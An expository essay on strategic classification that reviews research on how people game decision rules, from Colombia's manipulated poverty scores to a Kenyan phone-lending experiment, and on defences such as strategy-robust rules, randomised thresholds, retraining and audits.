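Graham thought that losing a legitimate email was about ten times as bad as receiving a spam message. With $C=10$ and $L=1$, the filter should block only messages that are at least 91% likely to be spam, which is close to the 90% Graham used. This caution lets some spam through even when spammers don't disguise it. When Dalvi and colleagues raised the penalty for blocking a legitimate email from 10 to 1,000, the ordinary filter missed 165 undisguised spam messages, up from 94.

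For a card payment, $L$ depends on the amount. Suppose declining an honest payment costs the bank $10 in phone calls and lost goodwill. The bank should then stop a $500 payment when the probability of fraud reaches 2%, but a $20 payment only when it reaches 33%. A sensible bank will therefore approve small payments that look far more suspicious than the large ones it stops, and fraudsters can discover this without seeing the model. *Adversarial classification* (2018) gives the example of fraudsters who find that a huge transaction is risky and make smaller ones more often. This is like splitting a cash deposit, except that no one has published a threshold for card payments. A bank can counter it by scoring all of a card's recent payments together, much as it has to add up a customer's cash transactions for the day.

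## Does publishing a rule make it easier to game?

Banks hide their fraud models because they expect fraudsters to exploit whatever they learn. That seems sensible, but researchers can rarely compare how people respond to the same rule when its workings are public and when they are hidden. Two studies come close to making this comparison. In Colombia, the government gave local officials the formula for a welfare score several years after the score came into use. In Kenya, researchers showed a rule to randomly chosen people and hid it from others.

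### A poverty score in Colombia

In the 1990s, Colombian municipalities interviewed households at home to find out who was poor. A computer program used the answers to about 24 questions, on subjects such as housing, utilities, schooling and income, to calculate a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. In towns and cities, people who scored 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance, and later other help such as housing improvements and food for the elderly. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the program, but each municipality ran its own interviews and entered its own data.

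Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined the records of about 18 million people from 1994 to 2003. In the early years they found no clear break in the scores at the threshold of 47. Some time after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998 there were many more people just below the threshold than just above it, and the gap widened in later years. A recession in 1999 made many Colombians poorer, but that wouldn't produce a sharp break at exactly 47. Camacho and Conover also applied the formula to national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which people had nothing to gain from their answers, and found no break in any of them.

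The recorded answers usually did produce the recorded score, so most of the manipulation was in the answers rather than the final scores. One municipality reported interviewing about 45,000 people on a single day, all of whom scored 31. They lived in different neighbourhoods but gave the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions, and their records listed the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry clerk. Nationwide, about 415,000 people had suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 91% were interviewed after 1997, and 97% scored below the threshold, compared with about half of the people in the 1993 survey.

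Camacho and Conover estimate very roughly that three million people, in a country of about 40 million, had their scores changed. That is about a third of the number who should have qualified. They put the cost at 7% of the health and social security budget.

The researchers suspected local politicians, who could win votes by making people eligible. Mayors couldn't serve consecutive terms, but they could help their party or their own later careers. The break at 47 was larger where the previous mayoral election had been closer, by 0.18 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase in competition. This pattern appeared in interviews from the six months before an election, but not in those from the preceding six months or the same season a year earlier. The break was also slightly smaller in places with more community organisations or higher newspaper circulation, where voters could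 presumably watch officials more closely. This doesn't rule out gaming by households, and there were stories of families who hid possessions or borrowed children.

Politicians exploited the system before they knew the formula. At first, many people believed an interview was enough to qualify, and municipalities carried out unusually many interviews around elections, especially in 1997. Once officials had the formula, these surges disappeared and the break at 47 appeared. Disclosure changed how politicians gamed the system, and probably made the gaming more harmful, because an extra interview doesn't in itself give anyone an undeserved benefit. But the public was also learning that they needed a low score, which made a false score more valuable to voters, so disclosure may not explain the whole change.

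Colombia's government gave its original formula to the people who kept the records, so the case is weak evidence of what would have happened if only households had learned it. In 2003 the government introduced a new questionnaire and kept the new formula secret. Camacho and Conover cite a later study that found that people manipulated the new system too.

### Paying Kenyans to change how they use their phones

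Some lenders in Kenya offer small loans through apps that assess applicants by how they use their phones. *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2023) describes an experiment with a similar app and 1,557 people in Nairobi. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid people according to what it inferred about them, such as whether they had a high income. It recorded more than 1,000 features, including calls, texts, location and battery level.

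The researchers first measured manipulation costs. In some weeks participants received the same payment whatever they did, which showed how they normally used their phones. In others the app offered each person a randomly chosen payment for changing one behaviour, such as 12 shillings for every incoming call, up to 250 shillings. Suppose someone normally sends $\bar x$ texts a week, earns $\beta$ cents for each text, and bears a cost of $\tfrac{1}{2}c(x-\bar x)^2$ for sending $x$ texts instead. Each further text is then more trouble than the last, and the person's best response is

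$$x^*=\bar x+\frac{\beta}{c}.$$

A large response to a small payment therefore means that $c$ is low. People sent about 25 more texts a week for each additional US cent per text, which would make $c$ about 0.04. In the researchers' full model, $c$ was 0.035 for sending texts and 0.48 for making calls, so the same payment would change the number of texts about 14 times as much as the number of calls.

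Incoming calls and texts were harder to change than outgoing ones, because they depend on other people. More complex features, such as the average length of calls or how much talking time varied, were the hardest to change. Paying people to change the average length of their calls had practically no effect.

Ordinary data doesn't show rule-makers how costly each behavior is for people to change. Average battery level was among the best predictors in the experiment, but it was also very easy to change. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, including academics and research staff, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the payments. The costs implied by their answers were generally too low and had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs.

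### A rule that allows for the response

The researchers used the measured costs to train a strategy-robust rule, which they compared with a standard rule that ignored gaming. With one feature, the robust rule chooses a constant $\alpha$ and a weight $\beta$ to minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\left[y_i-\alpha-\beta\left(\bar x_i+\frac{\beta}{c_i}\right)\right]^2,$$

where $y_i$ is the payment person $i$ should get. The only difference from an ordinary regression is the term $\beta/c_i$, the change in behaviour that the rule will cause. The researchers couldn't know $c_i$ for everyone the rule would assess, so they averaged over many random draws from the costs they had estimated.

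If everyone changed their behaviour by the same amount, lowering $\alpha$ would be enough to correct for it, much as the school in the earlier example raised its threshold to allow for bought points. The rule becomes less accurate when people respond by different amounts for reasons unrelated to their income. In Kenya, people at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as people at the 10th. Someone who sends few texts might have a high income, or might just be good at following the incentive. The robust rule therefore tends to give less weight to features that are easy to change. But it can give such a feature more weight if the people it is meant to identify find the change easier than others do.

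The table shows how the two rules for predicting income differed. The weights are in cents per call or text, and each rule could use at most three features.

| Feature | Manipulation cost ($c$) | Weight in standard rule | Weight in robust rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls made | 0.480 | 0.625 | 0.542 |
| Texts sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 0.065 | 0 |
| Texts in the evening | 0.057 | 0 | −0.121 |

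Both rules reward people for making calls, a behavior that is fairly hard to change. The robust rule cuts the penalty for sending texts by almost three-quarters, though it adds a penalty for evening texts.

### What disclosure cost in Kenya

In the last part of the experiment, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings to people it classified as high earners, and ran similar challenges for intelligence and other characteristics. Some participants learned only which characteristic the app rewarded. Others also saw the exact weights and had a calculator that showed how much each change would earn.

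People who had to guess the rule for income didn't guess well. On average they made fewer calls and sent more texts, the opposite of what the rule rewarded, though these changes were small enough to be due to chance. Those who saw the standard rule made about 14 more calls a week, but this result was only marginally significant.

Across all the characteristics, disclosure reduced the predictive performance of the standard rules by 17% and of the robust rules by 6%. An earlier version of the study, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), reported these reductions as 23% and 8%. Replacing a secret standard rule with a published robust one reduced performance by less than 8%. For income and intelligence alone, disclosure reduced the performance of the standard rules by 3% and caused no measurable loss for the robust rules.

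These figures suggest that a rule-maker who prepares for disclosure can avoid much of its harm, but I would not apply the percentages to a real lender.

Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income, so the rules were weak predictors to begin with. Each version of the income rule was tested on only 74 to 90 weekly results. The average payout was between $3 and $4, and borrowers who need a loan might try harder, for longer, and with help from friends. However, few real disclosures come with a calculator, which might make those rules harder to game.

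### When disclosure does harm

Cofone and Strandburg argue that governments and companies are too quick to cite gaming as a reason for secrecy. In their view, disclosure leads to harmful gaming only if all of the following hold:

- The assessed person can change something the rule uses.
- The better decision is worth more to that person than the change costs.
- The person can work out and coordinate changes to as many features as the rule requires.
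- The disclosure reveals something that wasn't already obvious.
- The change leads to a decision the person doesn't deserve.

The Kenyan results support the condition about how hard a behavior is to change, since people readily changed how many texts they sent but not how long their calls lasted. They also support the condition about obviousness, because participants knew that the app was meant to identify high earners but not that high earners made more calls and sent fewer texts.

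The evidence gives less support to Cofone and Strandburg's view that people will seldom be able to falsify the data. They reason that the assessed person usually has no part in recording it, and that breaking into someone else's database is difficult and risky. But Colombian officials entered the data themselves, and the New York teachers who raised exam scores also controlled the record. Credit washers get true debts removed just by disputing them.

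Cofone and Strandburg also expect complexity to protect a rule, because a person may have to change many features together. Complexity probably does protect a rule against people acting alone, as Ebrahimi and colleagues' college-application experiment suggests, but it offers less protection once someone can find a solution and share or sell it. The Colombian questionnaire allowed about 16 billion combinations of answers, yet officials only had to find one that gave a low score and could then use it for thousands of people.

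One proposal is to publish the features but not the weights. The Kenyan experiment compared full disclosure with none, so it can't show how safe this compromise is. Credit piggybacking is a reason for some caution, because customers only needed to know that an old account would help, not by how much. Other disclosures are much safer. The parole board described earlier could reveal what its model predicts and where the training data came from. This wouldn't help prisoners game the model, but critics could use it to argue that the model is unfair.

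It can be hard to tell whether people deserve the decision they get. Camacho and Conover acknowledge that if the Colombians whose scores were lowered were in need, the manipulation did some good and the real problem was the score. But if officials chose them for their votes or connections, the money probably went to the wrong people.

Tax audits don't fit the five conditions well. The US Internal Revenue Service uses a secret formula to choose which returns to audit, and it doesn't tell taxpayers their scores. One argument for this secrecy is that people who learned they were unlikely to be audited would cheat more, and they could do so without disguising themselves as a different kind of taxpayer.

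Cofone and Strandburg argue more persuasively that a rule-maker may want secrecy to hide bias or careless work, and can use the threat of gaming as a respectable excuse. They imagine a software company that screens applicants by whether they subscribe to computer magazines. The company would be right to expect gaming if it published this rule, but only because subscriptions are a poor proxy for skill. If it used grades in software engineering courses instead, it could publish the rule and encourage applicants to study.

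Bambauer and Zarsky examine the moves and countermoves that follow a disclosure. People can avoid assessment altogether, change their conduct, falsify data or flood the system with misleading cases. Rule-makers can respond by changing the rule, collecting more data or revealing less. One of their examples is American police guidelines for spotting drug couriers on motorways, which listed signs such as fast-food bags, an air freshener and a car key with no other keys on the ring. Couriers who learn these signs can avoid them. The police can then patrol bridges, which are hard to bypass, or use dogs, which can smell some drugs however the driver behaves.

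American police have to justify their searches and most of their stops, so they can't keep the rules behind them entirely secret. But even if the police published nothing, a large drug ring would learn about the rules from its own drivers' arrests, while an innocent traveller would not. Cofone and Strandburg ask what a disclosure adds to what people already know. It may add very little for experienced opponents whom the police have faced for a long time.

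### When a firm gains by publishing

Publishing a rule can even improve a firm's decisions. In *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) model a firm that uses two features to identify talented applicants. One, such as education, makes people more productive and is easier for talented people to acquire. The other is only correlated with talent, and anyone who knows about it can fake it with almost no effort.

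To illustrate the argument, suppose Cofone and Strandburg's software company secretly uses both course grades and magazine subscriptions to decide whom to hire. Good programmers are more likely to subscribe, so they stand out without especially high grades and have less reason to study. If the company publishes its rule, everyone subscribes, and subscriptions no longer help identify good programmers. Good programmers then have to study harder to stand out. If studying is much easier for them than for weaker applicants, only they will do enough of it, and the company can tell the two groups apart. If it is only slightly easier, both groups study more and the company can't separate them, but it may still gain because everyone it hires is more productive.

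The firm can therefore benefit most from disclosure when the feature it loses was a good predictor, because that is when talented people had the least reason to invest in anything else. A firm that looked only at its current model's accuracy would expect the opposite.

In most cases where the firm prefers to publish its rule, applicants would be better off if it stayed secret, because disclosure makes them spend more on qualifications. Both sides can gain from publication when the cost of qualifying is moderate and the firm hires everyone who pays it.

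Wang and colleagues deliberately leave out the advantage a firm could get by committing to a rule before anyone responds, so their result doesn't depend on it. The result requires the firm to have a feature that makes people more productive. A spam filter has no such feature, because effort can't turn a fraudulent message into one that people want. The result is also purely theoretical, and a firm would need to know a lot about its applicants' costs to tell whether it applied.

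### Guessing at a hidden rule

If people can't see a rule, they respond to what they believe it is. This can help or hurt the rule-maker, as the school from the earlier example shows. The school wants applicants whose quality is at least 60, and each applicant can inflate their score by just under 20 points.

| Actual threshold | Threshold applicants expect | Wrong decisions if hidden | Wrong decisions if published |
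|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 60 | 20% | none |
| 80 | 80 | none | none |
| 60 | 60 | 20% | 20% |
| 60 | 80 | none | 20% |

In the top row, qualified applicants between 60 and 80 think they are safe, buy nothing and are rejected. In the bottom row, the same applicants buy points they don't need, while unqualified applicants give up because they think the threshold is out of reach. The school makes no mistakes in that case, but only because applicants are wrong about the rule, and they may soon learn what it is.

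Ghalme and colleagues (2021) use the term "price of opacity" for the accuracy a rule-maker loses by hiding its rule. In the table, hiding the rule lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points in the top row and raises it by 20 in the bottom row. Secrecy can reduce accuracy most when the rule-maker has already allowed for gaming, because the rule then works only if people respond as the rule-maker expects.

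*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* studies a rule-maker that is still learning. People arrive one at a time, and the rule-maker can change its classifier after each person. Those who can't see the current classifier respond to a weighted average of the earlier ones, as students might judge a university by its published cutoffs from previous years. Each step back in time multiplies a classifier's weight by $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, so recent classifiers count for more.

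Let $k_{\text{out}}$ be the largest number of different sets of features that one person could present, and $k_{\text{in}}$ the largest number of different starting points from which people could arrive at the same set. Let $d$ measure how many examples it can take to find the right rule among the candidates. Leaving out constants and smaller factors, the worst-case numbers of mistakes are

$$\text{published: } k_{\text{out}}\,d \qquad\qquad \text{hidden: at most } \frac{k_{\text{in}}\,k_{\text{out}}\,d}{1-\gamma}.$$

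The factor $k_{\text{in}}$ arises because hiding the rule makes its mistakes less informative. If applicants can see the rule and have no way to satisfy it, they leave their features alone, so the rule-maker knows that anyone it rejected presented their true features. If they can't see the rule, they may change their features to meet a target that no longer exists. A rejected application could then have come from any of $k_{\text{in}}$ kinds of people, which makes it harder for the rule-maker to work out whom it misjudged.

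The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ reflects how long people remember old classifiers. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, the factor is 10. A rule-maker who corrects a mistake may keep making errors until people notice the change. The paper proves that each factor is unavoidable in some situations, but not that a rule-maker must always face both.

These are worst-case results for rule-makers that don't use randomness, and they assume that some candidate rule would judge everyone correctly once people had responded to it. A rule-maker that used this rule from the start would make no mistakes, whether or not it published the rule. The results therefore count against combining secrecy with frequent changes, as search engines and fraud teams do. They don't show that such companies would do better to publish their rules, because real opponents can use a published rule in ways that no candidate rule handles perfectly.

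### When outsiders work out a secret rule

Secrecy also fails if outsiders can infer a rule from its decisions. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2015 news report about a fraudster who spent several months studying how a digital lender approved loans, using 30 SIM cards to generate data. Once he understood the pattern, he took $30,000 in one day and disappeared.

The lender's secrecy helped by delaying the fraud for months, but the loss then came all at once, before the lender could learn from smaller mistakes. A rule-maker that relies on secrecy may also choose features that would be easy to fake if anyone knew about them, such as battery level in the Kenyan study, and so lose more when the secret gets out. Björkegren and colleagues therefore recommend a strategy-robust rule even to rule-makers who never intend to publish. In their experiment, the robust rules did about 1% better than the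 standard ones even when both were secret.

How quickly outsiders can infer a rule depends on how many decisions they see and how hard each one is to get. Spammers and search consultants can easily see many decisions, but a student who applies to a university once a year learns almost nothing from a rejection. American lenders have to tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, so each rejection contains a clue, but an applicant who wants another clue has to apply again.

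As with search rankings, uncertainty about the rule can still deter people who never work it out, especially if they dislike risk and, unlike the fraudster with 30 SIM cards, can't easily recover from failed attempts.

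## How can a rule be made harder to game, and who pays for it?

Since secrecy often only delays gaming, a rule-maker may prefer defences that still work once people know about them. It can raise its threshold, reward real improvement, retrain its model, leave some decisions partly to chance, or check what people submit. All of these can reduce gaming, but they often burden people who deserved approval from the start.

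### Raising the threshold

The school in the earlier example avoided every mistake by raising its threshold from 60 to 80, but half of the qualified applicants then had to buy points. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this kind of cost the "social burden" and define it as

$$\mathcal{B}(f)=\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{y:\,f(y)=+1}c(x,y)\;\middle|\;h(x)=+1\right].$$

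This is the average, over all qualified people, of the least each would have to spend to get in, including those who need to spend nothing. If a place is worth £10,000 to an applicant and each point costs £500, the school faces the following choice.

| Published threshold | Wrong decisions | Social burden per qualified applicant |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20% | nothing |
| 70 | 10% | £625 |
| 75 | 5% | £1,406 |
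| 80 | none | £2,500 |

Cutting the error rate from 20% to 10% costs the average qualified applicant £625, and cutting it to zero costs another £1,875. Milli and colleagues prove that any threshold more accurate than the one that ignores gaming also puts a higher burden on qualified people. Their proof assumes that looking more qualified costs more and looking less qualified costs nothing.

Milli and colleagues argue that earlier research mostly considered either ignoring gaming or maximising accuracy, and that the best choice will often lie between the two. An aid organisation that allocates help after a disaster must avoid wasting much of it on people who game the rule, but the people who most need help are also the least able to spend anything on proving it. A rule-maker could also start with a low threshold and raise it as people learn to game. Milli and colleagues mention self-published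 romance authors who shared ways of gaming Amazon's book recommendations in private chat groups, which suggests that this knowledge takes time to spread.

### When gaming costs some people more

So far, each point has cost every applicant to the school the same. Suppose instead that a point still costs city applicants 0.1 but costs rural applicants 0.2, because tutors are scarce in rural areas. Rural applicants can then add just under 10 points. With a threshold of 80, the school rejects rural applicants who start between 60 and 70, a quarter of the qualified rural applicants. Lowering the threshold to 70 would let them in, but it would also admit unqualified city applicants.

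| Published threshold | City applicants wrongly admitted | Rural applicants wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | those from 50 to 60 | none |
| 75 | those from 55 to 60 | those from 60 to 65 |
| 80 | none | those from 60 to 70 |

If the two groups are the same size, 5% of all decisions are wrong at each of these thresholds. Overall accuracy therefore gives the school no reason to prefer one threshold over another, although the choice matters a great deal to the applicants.

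Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, prove that when a rule-maker has to use one rule for both groups, any sensible threshold wrongly admits only people in the group that finds gaming easier and wrongly rejects only people in the other group. They also show that the strict threshold is the most accurate in a version of the model where the groups are equally large and each further point is harder to gain as the score rises. All the mistakes then fall on qualified people in the group that finds gaming harder.

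Hu and colleagues show that subsidising that group, an obvious remedy, can leave everyone except the rule-maker worse off. Suppose the school has a threshold of 70 and offers to pay half of the rural applicants' costs. Points now cost both groups the same, so the school can raise its threshold to 80 and make no mistakes. A rural applicant with a quality of 65 used to buy 5 points for £5,000 and now has to buy 15 for £7,500, even with the subsidy. Rural applicants between 70 and 80 used to pay nothing and now have to pay too. City applicants also need more points, and those who got in undeservedly lose their places.

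The harm comes from the higher threshold, so Hu and colleagues advise rule-makers who offer a subsidy to keep classifying people as they did before. If the school had started with a threshold of 80 and left it there, it would have used the same subsidy to admit the qualified rural applicants it was rejecting. Hu and colleagues also find cases in which the rule-maker and both groups would prefer that nobody could change their features.

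Raising a threshold can widen gaps between groups even if each point costs everyone the same to gain. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, and found that Black borrowers who repaid their debts tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. The Black borrowers therefore tended to need more points to reach a given threshold, and the difference in burden grew as the threshold rose. The difference grows faster if each point also costs Black borrowers more, which Milli and colleagues consider plausible because of the wage gap. The researchers assumed the costs per point rather than measuring them.

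### When some people know more about the rule

People also differ in how much they know about a rule. In Avasarala, Wang and Ziani (2025), in *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning*, the rule-maker controls how accurately people learn the weights it gives to their features. Take a rule with one feature and a true weight of $w$. People hear a figure that differs from $w$ by a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$, and changing the feature by an amount $\Delta$ costs them $\tfrac{1}{2}a\Delta^2$. If they take the figure at face value, their average gain is

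$$\frac{w^2-\sigma^2}{2a}.$$

People for whom $a$ is low gain the most when information is accurate. Their advantage shrinks as the information gets worse, because they make larger changes and so waste more effort when the figure is wrong. The gap closes when $\sigma$ equals $w$, but at that point neither group gains anything. The result is similar with two features. In an illustrative example from Avasarala and colleagues, the two groups gain 0.375 and 0.167 with full information, but both gain only about 0.034 at the point where they are equal. This kind of equality is hard to recommend because it leaves both groups worse off.

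More cautious people give less weight to information they know to be unreliable. For them, the gap between groups is often smallest when the rule-maker reveals part of the rule. But groups may also start with different knowledge. Someone in formal employment may understand how a bank treats salaries and tax returns, while someone with irregular work may know only how it treats cash flow. In this version of the model, hiding information can equalise the groups' score gains under every possible rule only if the disadvantaged group already understands the whole rule and the advantaged group doesn't, which Avasarala and colleagues expect to be rare.

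A rule-maker could instead limit the gap directly. *Desirable Effort Fairness and Optimality Trade-offs in Strategic Learning* (Efthymiou, Fedorova and Podimata, 2025) models people who learn about a rule from others in their own group, and requires the rule to give each group similar incentives to improve. This requirement makes the rule less accurate. In the paper's experiments with census data, the loss of accuracy was largest when the groups already differed in the features the rule was meant to encourage.

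### Rewarding real improvement

These costs would matter less if the effort people put into meeting a rule also made them better qualified. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, show how the choice of weights can encourage such effort, even when people could game every feature.

Their example is a teacher who grades students on a test and on homework. Students can study, which raises both marks, or cheat on the test and copy the homework. Suppose an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test, an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework, and an hour of studying adds 2 to each. If only the test counts, cheating raises the grade most. If the test and the homework each count for half the grade, an hour of studying raises the grade by 2 points and an hour of cheating or copying by only 1.5. With these numbers, studying raises the grade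 most as long as the test counts for between a third and two-thirds of it.

Now suppose an hour of studying adds only 1 point to each mark. A student could get the same marks from 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, and would have 20 minutes left over. No grading scheme can then make students only study, unless it sometimes punishes higher marks. In general, let $s_T$ and $s_W$ be the points that an hour of studying adds to the test and the homework, and $g_T$ and $g_W$ the points that an hour of cheating or copying adds. The teacher can get students to spend all their time studying if and only if

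$$\frac{s_T}{g_T}+\frac{s_W}{g_W}\ge 1.$$

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if any reasonable rule can produce the effort a rule-maker wants, a weighted sum of the features can too. The rule-maker needs features that honest effort improves together but that people have to fake separately. For instance, a review website could combine a restaurant's ratings with its number of visitors, because better food would raise both.

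Using several tests over time can also help. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) models people who face a series of increasingly demanding tests and are promoted for passing and demoted for failing. What they learn for one test still helps with the next, but any cheating has to be repeated. Let $\gamma$ be the share of a skill that people retain from one test to the next, and $\beta$ the value they place on a reward at the next test relative to the same reward now. If a unit of honest improvement takes effort $c^+$, the effective effort is only $(1-\beta\gamma)c^+$. With both $\beta$ and $\gamma$ at 0.9, that is 19% of the original effort. Honest improvement can therefore be worthwhile even when cheating takes much less effort at any single test. In this example, it stops being worthwhile if cheating takes less than 19% as much effort. Huang and colleagues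 prove that, under fairly mild conditions, a rule-maker can design a series of thresholds that people will pass honestly, up to any level. If the thresholds are too low, people may pass them partly by cheating.

These methods require the rule-maker to know which activities improve people. Miller and colleagues prove that finding this out is a problem of cause and effect. Suppose a procedure could take any dataset, along with any description of how hard each attribute is to change, and either produce a rule that leads to improvement or report that no such rule exists. We could tell it that people can change only their open-source work, to learn whether that work makes people better engineers or good engineers just do more of it. The procedure would find a rule that improves engineering skill only if the work causes the skill. Repeating this for every pair of related variables would reveal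 the direction of cause and effect throughout the data, which ordinary observational data generally can't settle.

Miller and colleagues don't conclude that the task is hopeless, since experiments can establish causes. The randomised trial of credit-builder loans was one such experiment. It found that the loans, a plausible way to improve borrowers, helped some and harmed others. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) offers a learning method that accounts for both the changes people make to their features and the real effects of those changes. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) examines a further problem, that people may not know the causal links either.

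A poorly chosen feature can also lead people to harm themselves. Kleinberg and Raghavan mention Virginia Eubanks's criticism of a tool that predicts the risk of child neglect partly from a family's use of public services. Parents who fear a high score might stop claiming food aid. Hu and colleagues warn that when a feature leads to real improvement, it could be even more troubling that some people find it harder to change than others, because those able to improve would then deserve their advantage according to the rule.

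### Retraining after people respond

A rule-maker that can't predict how people will respond can observe what they do and then refit its model. Suppose the school starts with a threshold of 60 and changes it each year if another threshold would have classified last year's students better. In the first year, everyone between 40 and 60 games their score up to exactly 60, and none of them is qualified, so the school raises the threshold to 61. Applicants then aim for 61, and most who reach it are still unqualified, so the school raises the threshold again.

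This continues until the threshold reaches 70. About half of the applicants who score exactly 70 are now qualified, so the school sees no reason in its data to raise the threshold further. It stops with 10% of its decisions still wrong, even though a threshold of 80 would remove all the mistakes. The school could discover this only by predicting how applicants would respond to a threshold it had never used.

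Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term "performative prediction" in 2020 for models that change the data they are meant to predict. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, describe retraining as follows. Let $\theta_t$ be the current rule, $\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)$ the data that people produce in response to it, and $\ell$ the loss from mistakes. The next rule is

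$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\left[\ell(\theta;z)\right].$$

A rule is "performatively stable" if retraining on the data it produces gives the same rule again. The school's threshold of 70 is stable in this sense. It isn't the most accurate threshold, but it costs qualified applicants £625, compared with £2,500 under the most accurate one. Milli and colleagues show that in their model, any stable threshold other than the most accurate one puts a lower burden on qualified people.

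Retraining may also fail to settle. Suppose a lender can give a feature any weight from 0 to 10, and starts at 10. The more weight it gives, the more people fake the feature, and the less weight the feature should get next time. If the best weight for next year is 10 minus half of this year's weight, retraining produces 5, 7.5 and 6.25, and eventually settles near 6.7. If people respond twice as strongly, the best weight is 10 minus this year's weight, and retraining alternates between 10 and 0 forever. A borrower who honestly acquired the feature in a year when it counted for a lot might apply in a year when it counts for nothing. The simulated spam filter that kept swinging between two levels of performance had much the same problem.

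Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles if a number $\rho$ is below 1. Roughly, $\rho$ measures how much a change in the rule changes the data and, through the data, the next rule. It is 0.5 in the lender's calmer case and 1 in the case that never settles. Even in that case a weight of 5 would be stable, and it is easy to find because the rule has only one weight. But Anagnostides and colleagues prove that with many weights and $\rho$ even slightly above 1, finding a stable rule can be as hard as finding an equilibrium in a general game, for which nobody knows an efficient method. This is a worst-case result, so some real systems may be much easier.

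A rule-maker can lower $\rho$ by penalising models that differ greatly from a simple default. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that a strong enough penalty may remove the useful stable rules, and the model might then settle only because the data have little effect on it. Other researchers have found that updating the model more slowly or more quickly than people adapt to it can also make retraining more stable.

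### Leaving some decisions to chance

A threshold encourages gaming because a single point can decide whether an applicant is admitted. The school could instead admit nobody below 50 and everybody above 70, and let the chance of admission rise by 5 percentage points for each point in between. Each extra point in that range would then be worth 5% of £10,000, or £500. A point also costs £500, so applicants would gain nothing by buying points and wouldn't buy any.

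The school would get 5% of its decisions wrong, admitting some applicants between 50 and 60 and rejecting some between 60 and 70. A fixed threshold of 75 is just as accurate when everyone pays £500 a point, but it costs the average qualified applicant £1,406. Most of the people who risk losing the lottery are better off too. An applicant with a quality of 62 has to spend £9,000 to get a place worth £10,000 when the threshold is 80, but has a 60% chance of getting it for nothing in the lottery. City and rural applicants also have the same chances, since neither group buys points.

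Mark Braverman and Sumegha Garg, in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020), prove that a rule-maker needs some randomness to get the best balance between accuracy and what qualified people spend. In many natural cases, the best rule gives nobody a reason to change their features, as in the school's lottery. They also point out that the rule-maker has to commit to such a rule, as the school did with its threshold of 80. Once applicants have left their scores alone, the school can see exactly who is qualified and will be tempted to drop the lottery. The lottery would also work badly if rejected applicants could keep reapplying until they won, and many people would object to a school that treated two identical applicants differently.

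Randomness can also help a rule-maker that is still learning. In *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, people arrive one at a time, and the rule-maker draws a rule at random for each. It does better if it announces the chosen rule before the person responds. If it keeps the rule secret, its average error may never approach that of the best fixed rule.

One of the paper's methods usually applies a rule drawn from the candidates that have made no known mistakes, but occasionally it accepts the next person whatever their features. That person has no reason to game, so the rule-maker sees their true features and can discard every candidate that would have misjudged them. With 1,000 candidate rules and 10,000 people, the method would accept about 260 people this way. An email provider could probably tolerate that, but a lender would have to make about 260 loans without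 assessing the borrowers. The method also requires people to hear about the rule in time to respond to it, which is unrealistic for a credit history that takes years to build.

The benefit of randomness also has a limit when one of the candidate rules is perfect. Let $k$ be the largest number of other sets of features that one person could present, and $d$ a measure of how many examples it can take to find the right rule. Leaving out constants, once more than $dk^2$ people have arrived, even the best random method makes about $dk$ mistakes in the worst case, roughly as many as a method without randomness. With $d=5$ and $k=20$, the advantage would disappear after about 2,000 people. If no candidate is perfect, a random method can approach the best candidate about as quickly as if nobody gamed at all.

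### Checking what people submit

Lenders verify incomes and tax authorities audit returns, but most models of strategic classification leave such checks out. In those models, the rule-maker can respond to an easily faked feature only by giving it less weight, which hurts honest people whom the feature would have helped. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) models a firm that chooses its classifier and its audits together.

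In their example, an applicant falls just short of a lender's threshold. The applicant can honestly earn a credential at a cost of 0.6, fake a higher income at a cost of 0.3, or overstate their assets at a cost of 0.2. Acceptance is worth 1 and getting caught is worth −1, so getting caught is 2 worse than being accepted. If the lender detects a fake with probability $p$, the risk adds $2p$ to the expected cost of faking.

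| Chance of detection | Faking income | Overstating assets | Earning the credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 20% | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 40% | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The applicant overstates their assets when the audit rate is 5% but earns the credential when it is 40%, although the classifier and the direct costs haven't changed. Whether people game a feature or improve therefore depends partly on how carefully someone checks it. Audits also let the lender keep using an informative feature that it might otherwise have to drop.

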